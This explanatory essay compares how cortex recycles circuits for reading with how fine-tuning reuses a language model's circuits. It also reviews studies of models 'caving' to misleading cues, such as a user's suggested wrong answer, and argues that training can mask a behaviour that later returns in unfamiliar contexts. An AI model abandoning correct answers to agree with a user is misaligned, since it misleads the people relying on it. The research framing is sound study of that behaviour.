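The 512 units that feed CORnet-Z's outputs have no spatial arrangement, so the network can develop word units but not a word area. Topographic networks arrange their units as if on a sheet of cortex. Blauch (2025) explains that these networks can develop maps resembling those in the brain if training also favours short connections or similar responses in neighbouring units.

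*Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*, a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, used a network of this kind to examine what word-selective units had responded to before word training. The network learned from natural images and then trained for 50 more passes with word images added. Some of the units that became word-selective had been "labile", meaning they weren't selective for any category, while others had preferred faces. The new word units clustered together, especially in later layers.

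The labile units fit the revised recycling hypothesis, in which reading develops in weakly specified cortex, while the face units fit the original version better. Testing whether labile units are more likely to become word units requires comparing the two groups' conversion rates. If 80 of 800 labile units and 10 of 100 face units converted, the rate would be one in ten in both groups, and a unit's earlier preference would have made no difference.

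### Comparison with brain recordings

Van Vliet and colleagues, in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, retrained a different image network, VGG-11, on Finnish words and compared its layers with MEG recordings from 15 people. They focused on three brain responses. The first, at about 100 milliseconds, is strongest for words covered in visual noise. The second, at about 150 milliseconds, is stronger for letters than for other symbols. The third, at about 400 milliseconds, is stronger for real and made-up words than for strings of consonants.

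Before the network learned any words, all of its layers behaved like the 100-millisecond response. Training on words brought the later layers closer to the other two responses, but the network also needed random noise in its units' activity and a larger vocabulary to match all three. The final network recognised 10,000 words with over 99 percent accuracy.

The researchers kept adjusting the network until it matched these recordings, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. However, the network later reproduced several findings from other experiments. In its published assessment, the journal eLife called the findings "solid" but said the conclusions would be much stronger with quantitative evidence that the model reproduces known features of human vision, such as feedback connections and sensitivity to word frequency, or that its accuracy and mistakes resemble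 people's.

Van Vliet's team acknowledges that the network was not sensitive to word frequency, even though common words had appeared more often in its training. This may be because the researchers reduced the differences in frequency, apparently by raising each word's frequency to the power 0.2. A word 1,000 times as common as another would then appear only about four times as often.

Networks first trained on objects needed fewer passes to learn the words, as recycling predicts. However, networks that started with random weights could also end up matching all three responses. As with addition in blocks of digits, the task alone can produce much of the final result.

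The team also used linear regression to predict brain activity from each layer. The network trained only on objects predicted it almost as well as the one that could read. Much of the relevant information may therefore have been present before word training, which may mainly have changed how strongly the layers responded to it. But the researchers found this measure unhelpful for judging how well a model fits the brain, so it may be too crude to detect what changed.

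### Why so little was lost

Reading cost Agrawal and Dehaene's networks almost nothing. The illiterate networks, which had trained for as long in total, classified 36.8 percent of photographs correctly, and the literate ones 36.4 percent, with a spread of 0.4 points between literate networks. The most likely reason is that the photographs stayed in the training set. With equal numbers of photographs and words, the second stage of training in effect minimised

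$$L = L_{\text{objects}} + L_{\text{words}},$$

where each term measures the errors on one kind of picture. A change that helped reading but damaged object recognition would increase the first term, and later training would tend to correct it. Words also had their own outputs, so they didn't need to take over those for objects. The network clearly had room for both skills, but we don't know whether its object recognition would have survived without the practice. Children get such practice too, but a model fine-tuned only on new material does not.

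Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the topographic network also kept training on images and still got worse at other categories. A topographic network may have fewer places to represent words, so learning them may displace more of the other categories. This is only a guess, because the networks also differ in other ways.

The photograph score could also miss some of the damage. Sorting photographs into object categories doesn't measure how well a network tells one face from another, and Agrawal and Dehaene took the faces for their selectivity test from a separate collection. Reading could therefore compete with face recognition, an effect researchers have looked for in children, without changing the score.

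A better test of how much practice with photographs matters would be to retrain a copy of the network on words alone, then reintroduce the photographs and measure how quickly it relearns to recognize objects. If object recognition collapsed but returned within one or two passes through the photographs, most of the machinery for it must have survived. Van Vliet and colleagues retrained their network on words alone, but they were interested in how it compared with the brain, not in what it had forgotten.

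### Speech, lessons and mirror writing

The network reads only in a narrow sense. Its outputs are 1,000 fixed labels with no sounds attached, so it can't pronounce "lerm" or recognise any word outside its list. According to CEA's account, speech affects how people's visual system represents words, and a model of this would need feedback and would have to combine visual and speech input.

The network also learned to read differently from children, who typically start with letters and their sounds. It started with whole words, training on 1,300 pictures of each. Over 30 passes through the pictures, it processed every word 39,000 times, always with the correct answer supplied.

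Another omission concerns mirror images, which provide some of the clearest evidence that reading interferes with an older visual function. Engineers often flip photographs at random during training, which teaches a network to treat an object and its mirror image alike. Agrawal and Dehaene skipped this step because it would have turned the words into mirror writing. Their network may still have learned some tolerance for mirror images from photographs of objects facing both ways, but its training never created the conflict that children face when they learn to tell "b" from "d". Flipping the photographs but not the words would create that conflict, and researchers could then inspect the network to see whether it unlearns the tolerance or overrides it.

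## What limits new learning in cortex and in fine-tuning

Brains and language models both tend to reuse existing circuits to learn something new, but for different reasons. In cortex, the limits are mostly biological. Many long-range connections are in place before a child starts school, neurons at each site already respond to some shapes more than others, and cortex becomes harder to change with age. In a language model, training can change any weight at any time, so if a fine-tuned model stays close to its base model, this must be due to the training method and the starting weights.

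### Monkeys that learned symbols early or late

Srihasam, Mandeville and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of age in *Behavioral and anatomical consequences of early versus late symbol training in macaques*. They taught juvenile and adult monkeys the value of ten digits and 16 letters. Every day for two years, the monkeys practised choosing between two symbols at a time. Choosing a 0 earned no juice, a 9 earned nine drops, and a J, the most valuable symbol, earned 25.

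The juveniles learned the symbols much better than the adults. On a similar task in which more dots meant more juice, the two age groups did equally well, so the adults weren't simply worse at picking the larger reward. In brain scans, all three juvenile learners had regions that responded more to the learned symbols than to unfamiliar shapes or faces, but neither of the two adult learners did.

Five monkeys is a very small sample, and the adults' weaker performance might explain the missing regions. A follow-up experiment makes that explanation less likely. Srihasam and colleagues trained seven more juveniles and found no significant relationship between how well a monkey performed and the size or strength of its new regions.

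Adult cortex can still change. The Portuguese and Brazilian adults who learned to read late developed a stronger response to writing at the usual site. *Sequential experience reshapes population representations in visual cortex* reports that experience can reorganise the combined responses of neurons in adult macaques. Perhaps adults mainly lose the ability to gather similar neurons into a patch large enough for a scanner to detect. That would fit the findings of Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017). In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, they scanned young monkeys repeatedly and found that face-selective patches emerged during the first year and then changed very little.

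The follow-up experiment also shows how local tuning limits where a skill can develop. The juveniles learned three sets of 26 shapes: letters and digits, blocky figures like Tetris pieces, and cartoon faces. The task and rewards were the same for all three sets, but each set produced its own patch, in a similar place across monkeys, regardless of which set they learned first. The patches followed an existing gradient in the cortex. The patch for cartoon faces formed where cortex responds more to curves and the centre of gaze, and the patch for blocky figures formed nearer to cortex that responds more to straight lines and the periphery. Preferences for curvature and for position in the visual field vary together across this cortex, so the experiment couldn't determine which mattered.

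The cartoon faces are a surprising case for neuronal recycling because the new patch formed beside the existing face patches, which had the most similar function. After training, the face patches responded less to cartoon faces than to monkey faces. Cortex that had already specialised apparently didn't take on the new category. This fits the revised hypothesis that new skills develop in weakly specified cortex.

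### Changing a network in a few directions

When engineers fine-tune a large model, they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is a table of weights in one layer, the new table is

$$W' = W + BA .$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so engineers train only $2 \times 16 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ numbers, less than 1 percent as many as $W$ contains.

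$A$ reduces the layer's 4,096 input values to 16 weighted sums, and $B$ turns those sums into adjustments to the layer's outputs. If all 16 sums are zero for an input, the layer treats it as it did before fine-tuning. Sixteen sums are too few for a skill that requires the layer to respond differently to hundreds of unrelated patterns.

LoRA limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not the size of the change. A change in a single direction can be enough to block a mechanism that passes its result along that direction, so LoRA hardly restricts masking. The limit on directions disappears if engineers train all the weights, and it loosens if they add several LoRA updates in succession, since two rank-16 updates can add up to a change of rank 32.

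### Small steps from the base model

A second limit applies even when every weight can change. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be one of the network's output scores for input $x$, with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights. For small changes,

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$ lists how much the output would change if each of the base model's weights increased slightly. As long as the linear approximation holds, fine-tuning can only add or subtract different amounts of these existing effects.

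The approximation also gives a measure of closeness. A training step on one input $x'$ changes the output for another input $x$ in proportion to

$$k(x, x') = \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

If the same weights influence the outputs for two inputs in the same way, practice on one input carries over to the other. Researchers can compute $k$, a measure of this shared influence, before training begins, but Dehaene's law has no such measure.

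A toy mechanism shows what small changes can't do. Suppose that a first step of strength $u$ detects a pattern, a second step of strength $v$ connects the detector to the output, and the output is $uv$. If training changes the strengths by $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$, the output changes by

$$v_0\,\Delta u + u_0\,\Delta v + \Delta u\,\Delta v ,$$

and the linear approximation keeps only the first two terms. If the base model already has the detector ($u_0 = 1$) but no connection ($v_0 = 0$), training can add the connection. If the base model has neither, both terms are zero. Small changes can therefore put an old detector to a new use, but they can't build a detector and its connection together.

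Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, examined when the approximation is reliable. They added a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ for moving away from the base weights. For training on squared error, and assuming that the network is smooth enough near its starting point, they proved that the distance moved by time $t$ is at most

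$$C \, E_0 \, \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $E_0$ is the base model's error on the new task and $C$ depends on how sharply the outputs respond to the weights. With the penalty, the bound levels off. Without it, the last factor becomes $t$, so the bound keeps growing for as long as training continues. The guarantee is weakest for long training on a task at which the base model is poor, which is exactly the case that matters for installing something new. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning did not always follow the approximation.

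### A penalty for moving away

The third limit comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers often reward good answers while penalising the model for changing its answers too much. With $\pi_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ for the new probability, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution is

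$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is largest when the two are equal.

Suppose one answer earns a reward 1 higher than all the others and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty then limits the rise in its odds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 ends at about 0.96, but one that starts at 0.00000001 ends at only about 0.0002 with the same reward.

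This limit is very sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor becomes $e^{20}$, and the second answer's probability ends at about 0.83. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the best answer, however unlikely it was at first. But training can only reward answers that the model generates, and an answer with a probability of 0.00000001 comes up about once in a hundred million attempts. Rewarding partial progress could overcome this problem, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond what their base versions can do.

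### Forgetting depends on the data

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They compared imitation of fixed examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by imitation had lost much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks. In mathematics, even small gains from imitation came with sharp losses on those benchmarks.

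The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task. A curve based on it accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The size of the weight changes didn't predict forgetting consistently.

Shenfeld and colleagues showed why the data matter in a smaller experiment. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. If the network already tends to give a 4 an even label, rewarding any even answer doesn't push it to change, but training it to imitate examples that label the 4 as "8" forces a change that the task doesn't require. Imitation isn't harmful in itself, since the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when the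 researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to its existing answers and trained it to imitate those.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to examples the model generates during training, rather than to the KL penalty. Generating new examples on each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting, but imitating only examples from the original model was not enough.

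These benchmark scores can't show whether a model has lost an old mechanism or merely masked it. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model on the old tasks and measure how much less training it needs than it did the first time.

### Longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

Cortex becomes harder to change with age, and one might expect the same of a network as pretraining continues. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using published copies of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion weights, saved throughout its pretraining. The base model kept improving, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a reasoning benchmark. The researchers found no such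 decline in a version with seven billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

Long pretraining seems to make fine-tuning harder for nearly the opposite reason that ageing limits learning in cortex. The adult monkeys' cortex was stable but failed to form new regions. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more performance. A long-trained network is fragile, so an update of a given size damages more of its existing abilities. Smaller updates protect those abilities but can leave the new task half learned.

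Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this fragility to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually lower it toward the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, which kept a constant rate for most of pretraining, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until engineers lowered the rate, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Lowering the rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and sensitivity still rose with the number of training tokens.

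Engineers also have some control over how well a model adapts. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a one-billion-weight model, pretrained with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. At every learning rate, more decay gave better results after fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes other changes to pretraining that make a model less sensitive to later updates.

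How abruptly training switches to the new objective also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes fine-tuning OLMo-1B with a gradual shift from the pretraining objective to the new one. With this gradual shift, the copy with the longest pretraining gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets, even though it was expected to be the most damaged.

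Networks can also lose plasticity in the ordinary sense. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 to 27 million weights on one language after another, tested how well they then learned Vietnamese, and used the results to estimate when each model's ability to learn began to decline. This decline is more like that of ageing cortex, but it involves many changes of task, whereas a typical fine-tuned model has gone through only a few.

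### Forecasting where a skill will form

If old circuits limit new learning, researchers should be able to predict from the base model which components a fine-tuned model will use. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, attempted such a forecast. They first fine-tuned the model very lightly, on 1 percent of the data and at 1 percent of the usual learning rate. They then extrapolated from this small change $\Delta$ using

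$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + K\Delta)\big] \cdot K\Delta .$$

Here $E$ is a component's causal effect on the answer, estimated by a fast approximation to activation patching, and $S$ is how quickly that effect changes as the weights change. $K$ is how many times further full training would go. Nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, so the researchers averaged the results over ten values of $K$.

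To test the forecast, they trained only the 20 percent of weights it ranked highest in Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and compared the results with those from other ways of choosing weights. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems.

| How the researchers chose the weights to train | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 43.8% |
| By importance in the base model | 55.8% |
| By importance after the light fine-tuning | 87.2% |
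| By forecast | 98.8% |

The weights that the base model already used for arithmetic were only a little better than random ones, and on logic problems they were slightly worse, at 87.5 percent against 88.3. This fits poorly with a simple version of recycling, in which a new skill develops wherever the closest existing function is. The first small step of training was a much better guide. The base model's weights still determine where that step goes, but this depends on what training can easily change as well as on what the components currently do.

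However, training all the weights gave 15.7 percent, which suggests that the shared training settings suited some methods much better than others. The tasks also required very short answers. The weights most useful to train aren't necessarily the ones the skill depends on afterwards, but Chen and colleagues report that their forecast matched the fully fine-tuned model's circuit better than the base model's circuit did.

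### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike writing systems, fine-tuning data have not evolved to suit the learner, so if a model fails to learn a skill, the cause could be its data as much as its circuits.

The cortex also has a spatial layout. Neighbouring neurons share many inputs and long fibres take up space, so a new skill tends to form a patch and compete with whatever is next to it. Attention heads in the same layer of a language model have no such neighbours, because they all read the same running list of numbers. But the layers run in order, so an early layer can't use the result of a later one within the same step. A new behaviour that depends on a late result may therefore have to develop in a still later layer, even if an early layer has a more suitable component.

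The most important difference between fine-tuning and cortical learning is that engineers choose the objective and the data. Learned visual regions, including those in people who played Pokémon intensively as children, appear in consistent positions, which *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* attributes to a shared inherited architecture. No comparable constraint forces engineers to use LoRA, a KL penalty or a low learning rate. A finding that fine-tuning reuses old circuits therefore holds only for the training method that produced it, until researchers repeat it with others.

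### What recycling predicts

The toy mechanism suggests that fine-tuning should install a behaviour quickly if the base model already has suitable detectors and only needs to connect them to the output. The new behaviour should then use old components and make errors like those of the old method, as when Llama adds months in base 10. A behaviour that needs both new detectors and new connections should take much longer to learn. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, behaviours that the base model almost never produces should remain rare. If a model quickly learned a behaviour unlike its existing ones, using components that previously had no related role, that would count against recycling.

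The same arithmetic predicts when training against a behaviour will mask it instead of suppressing it. Let $m$ be the strength of an old mechanism, $g$ the strength of the gate that passes on its result, and $gm$ the output. If training pushes the output to zero by gradient descent in very small steps, $m^2 - g^2$ stays constant. Starting from $m = 10$ and $g = 1$, the gate falls to 0 while the mechanism falls only to $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. The output is then correct, so training stops changing the mechanism. Engineers usually use optimisers that even out the step sizes between weights. With these, both numbers would fall by about 1, leaving the mechanism almost intact at about 9.

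Masking should therefore be common when a mechanism is strong and a small change can block it. Training blocks the mechanism for inputs similar to the training examples, as measured by $k$, but may leave it active for others, so the old behaviour should return in unfamiliar contexts and after brief retraining.

Suppressing the mechanism should require more specific conditions. If the gate and the mechanism start out equally strong, they weaken together. The mechanism should also weaken if the new task requires its components to respond differently. For example, learning to tell "b" from "d" conflicts with treating mirror images alike. Erasing the mechanism should be even rarer, because other behaviours often depend on the same components.

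### The small-budget explanation

Fine-tuning might look conservative only because engineers stop it early. In the toy mechanism, suppose training aims for an output of $uv = 1$ and moves both strengths in proportion to their gradients. If the detector already exists ($u = 1$, $v = 0$), the output reaches one half after about 0.6 units of time. If both strengths start at 0.1, it takes 2.3 units, and if both start at 0.001, it takes 6.9. A short run would get that far only in the first case, and an observer might conclude that networks can't build new mechanisms, even though the slowest case needs only about twelve times as long as the fastest. Learning fails to start only if both strengths are exactly zero.

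The two explanations make different predictions about what happens as training continues.

| Outcome | If old circuits limit learning | If small budgets explain the reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Old components still carry the behaviour after much longer training | New components gradually take over |
| Suppress | The mechanism weakens mainly when the new task conflicts with it | Any sufficiently long training against the behaviour weakens the mechanism |
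| Mask | The mechanism stays intact behind the block | The mechanism fades, and masking turns into suppression |

Some evidence favours the small-budget explanation. Rofin and colleagues compared models that had reached the same training loss and found that higher learning rates had moved their internal representations further from the base model. How much of the old structure survives depends partly on a setting engineers choose. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained their small digit network until it stopped improving, and reinforcement learning still left it closer to the original than imitation did, so stopping early can't explain that difference.

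Training for longer wouldn't settle the question, because once a behaviour is reliable there is little left to correct, and an old circuit could survive for that reason alone. A stronger test would be a task on which the old method keeps making mistakes that a new one would avoid, such as counting months past December. Researchers could train all the weights at several learning rates, without a KL penalty, and train a randomly initialised network on the same data for comparison. If the fine-tuned model still relied on the old method after the other network had learned a better one, limited training would no longer be a plausible explanation.

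## What fine-tuning changes in a language model's circuits

The toy mechanism with a detector and a connection predicts that fine-tuning will mostly connect old detectors to new outputs. To test this in real models, researchers have to find the circuit behind a behaviour in both the base model and its fine-tuned version. Most who have done this report that the old components survive, but they disagree about how many of the connections do, and some of their measurements are weaker evidence than they seem.

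### Two ways to compare circuits

In one method, cross-model patching, researchers run both models on the same prompt and copy a component's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If this shifts the base model's behaviour toward the fine-tuned model's, part of the difference between the models passes through that component. For an attention head, researchers can also copy only the attention pattern, which is how much the head attends to each earlier token. But earlier layers influence this pattern, so a successful patch shows where a difference has its effect, which may not be where training changed the parameters.

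The other method uses rankings. Researchers rank the components of each model by their effect on the behaviour, keep the top of each list, and measure the overlap with the Jaccard index,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

Two top-10 lists that share eight heads contain 12 different heads between them, so their overlap score is 8/12 = 0.67. Sharing nine heads gives 0.82, and sharing seven gives 0.54. These scores are all far above chance, since two lists drawn at random from 500 heads would share only 0.2 heads on average. But rankings are relative, so a head can drop out of the top ten because other heads have become stronger, much as a patch of a child's cortex can stop counting as limb-selective when its response to words rises.

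A circuit also has edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Two models may use the same ten heads but connect them differently. A language model can have hundreds of thousands of edges, too many to patch one by one, so researchers usually estimate an edge's importance as

$$\left| (a' - a) \cdot g \right| ,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the sending component's outputs on two contrasting prompts, and $g$ is the average rate at which the answer changes with the signal along that edge. An edge scores high if the signal differs between the prompts and the answer is sensitive to it.

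### Early evidence of enhancement

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) used cross-model patching to study how models fine-tuned on instructions, code and mathematics track entities, such as which object is in which box. The fine-tuned models kept the base model's circuit and did better at the task because the old mechanisms worked better.

That training data was general and didn't target the task. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2-small on a single task instead. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that has occurred only once. Researchers already knew the circuit for this task well. Some attention heads detect that "Mark" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "Mark",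 and "name movers" copy "Rebecca" to the output. "Negative name movers" lower the score of "Rebecca", and backup heads take over if researchers disable the name movers.

Chhabra and colleagues trained the model for up to 100 passes through the data and identified the circuit at several points. On average, the model scored the right name 6.3 higher than the repeated one after one pass and 26.8 higher after 100. Over the same period, the circuit grew only from 1.9 to 2.7 percent of the network, and the added components did the same jobs as old ones. After 100 passes, the components of the original circuit accounted for all but about 0.4 of the new circuit's score.

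One backup head became a regular name mover. Copying the fine-tuned heads' attention patterns into the original model also improved its performance. The researchers call this amplification and found no new mechanism at any stage. When they instead trained the model on sentences that ended in a random name, the name movers could no longer copy the correct name, and this change was also in the existing heads.

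It is odd that the negative name movers also became stronger, because they lower the very score that training raises. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggest a possible reason. They found that some parts of a network oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, even when nobody has interfered with the network. Within the normal range of activity, the contribution of such a part is

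$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma \lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal and $\gamma$ is negative. In GPT-2-small's name circuit, all seven heads that followed this law were of the opposing kind. If fine-tuning strengthens a signal, these heads should push back harder without any change to their own weights, and a count of amplified heads would overstate how many of them training had changed. This is only a conjecture about Chhabra's results, since a hundred passes of fine-tuning may take the signal well outside the range in which Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the law.

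### Tasks on which the base model does badly

GPT-2 gets about 98 percent of the name problems right without any fine-tuning, so there is little need for training to build anything new. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to the earlier studies in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, did badly before fine-tuning.

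| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after training all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.30% | 79.20% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.75% | 95.75% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.70% | 91.50% |
| Least common multiple | 18.80% | 91.40% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.00% | 100.00% |

To follow the circuits, the researchers saved copies of the model during LoRA fine-tuning and took the top 5 percent of edges in each copy as its circuit. They then computed a rate of change,

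$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{s_{t \to t+1}}{S_0} ,$$

where $s_{t \to t+1}$ is the number of edges that entered or left the circuit between one copy and the next, and $S_0$ is the number in the original circuit. They did the same for components. Edges changed two to three times as much as components, and Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing parts.

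This measure makes edges look less stable than components for two reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning. First, in a circuit built from edges, a component stays as long as at least one of its edges does. Second, an edge near the 5 percent cut-off that drops out of one copy and returns in the next counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up the same.

Wang and colleagues also used the changed edges to guide fine-tuning, which gives better evidence that these edges matter. They gave larger LoRA updates to the five layers where edges had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the advantage was only half a percentage point. They didn't test choosing layers by how much the components had changed, so we don't know whether edges are a better basis for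 choosing layers.

The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Chhabra's group examined what each head does, while Wang's counted connections without establishing what the surviving components do. Both descriptions could fit a circuit in which fine-tuning strengthens what the heads already do but changes some of the connections that carry signals to them. Counting connections in the name circuit would show how much of the disagreement is due to the tasks.

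### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

More recent studies mostly compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have fine-tuned to answer questions and follow requests. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. For example, the prompt may state that "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" before the model has to name his sport. Earlier work had found "context heads" that promote the answer in the prompt and "memory heads" that promote the one learned in pretraining. The table shows how often three pairs of models followed the false statement, and how much their circuits overlapped.

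| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model follows the false statement | 67.5% | 64.5% | 87.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model follows it | 26.3% | 22.0% | 36.9% |
| Overlap of heads | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of top 50 edges | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to follow a false claim stated on its own. It made little difference when the same claim came in a short, detailed passage, which every model followed at least 87 percent of the time.

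An edge overlap of 0.39 means that 28 of the 50 strongest edges were the same before and after tuning, and 0.61 means that 38 were. So a quarter to nearly half of these edges changed. Only two or three heads per family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory.

The researchers also strengthened or weakened the heads they had identified, and the models' answers shifted in the predicted direction in all 36 tests. Suppressing five context heads made the base models follow false statements 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while disabling random heads in the same part of the network had almost no effect. These interventions are more convincing evidence than the overlap scores because they show the heads affect behaviour both before and after tuning.

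Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning gates the circuit and doesn't rewire it, but their decision rule made this conclusion likely. They counted an overlap above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low, and they used only the overlap in heads to choose between gating and rewiring. With top-10 lists, at least six of the ten heads would have had to change for a finding of rewiring. Changed edges could only qualify a finding of gating, so the pattern that Wang's group describes as a new circuit would count here as "gating, rewired edges". Pandere and colleagues set these limits in advance, so they couldn't adjust the rule to suit the results, but that doesn't make it the right rule. Qwen's head overlap of 0.60 is on the boundary, although a separate ranking of the top ten heads gave at least 0.67 for all three families.

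The study also doesn't establish what caused the new scepticism. The heads' average balance between prompt and memory hardly changed, yet the models' behaviour shifted by 41 to 50 points. To find the cause, researchers would have to transfer something from one version of the model to the other and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### One circuit for several misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) made transfers of this kind in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a cue pointing to a wrong option. They used four main types of cue: a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B"; a fake earlier answer attributed to the model; an irrelevant fact about the wrong option; and a worked example that answers the same question with the wrong option. They call a switch to the cued option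 "caving".

These biases seem to share much of their circuitry, though researchers usually treat them as separate. In three of the five models tested, Gupta and colleagues reset eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue, which reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches across the four types of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. In two models, the researchers also left out one type of cue when selecting the heads, and resetting those heads still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switches caused by that type. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

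Next, the researchers copied these heads' query and output weights from the base model into the fine-tuned model. Query weights help determine which parts of the text a head draws on, and output weights determine what it adds to the running list of numbers. If fine-tuning had built cue-following into these weights, the fine-tuned model should have caved less after the swap, but its behaviour barely changed. The method can detect an effect, since copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model did increase caving. Whatever fine-tuning changed about cue-following must therefore be mostly outside these weights.

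Most of the base models already caved when the researchers gave them the questions as plain text. This counts against the common explanation that training on people's preferences teaches models to cave, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Comparisons in chat format don't show this caving, because most base models can hardly answer a question laid out as a chat, and a model can't abandon a right answer it never gives. In plain text, fine-tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six model families. It increased caving in OLMo-2, from 33 to 43 percent, though the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text the model generated.

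### What 200 examples can activate

Fine-tuned models cave in chat format, while their base models mostly don't. To test how much training this takes, Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant answers, none of which contained a cue. The model then caved in chat format at least as often as Tulu-3, which was trained from the same base model to imitate 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code instead had about the same effect.

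These experiments also test the prediction that separate fine-tuning runs on one base model will use the same components. The researchers had identified eight heads in Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama. Resetting those heads reversed 54 to 73 percent of the switches in the models trained on assistant answers, and 37 to 58 percent in those trained on code. The prediction largely holds, since models trained on different data used much the same heads, but a considerable share of the switches didn't depend on those eight.

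The base model could already cave before fine-tuning, since lighter interventions also bring out the behavior. On questions where a fine-tuned model caves, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's caving rate from 22 to 69 percent. The chat format was important, because in another test the base model caved on 46 percent of questions when the eight texts were labeled as user and assistant turns, and on none when the same texts appeared as plain questions and answers.

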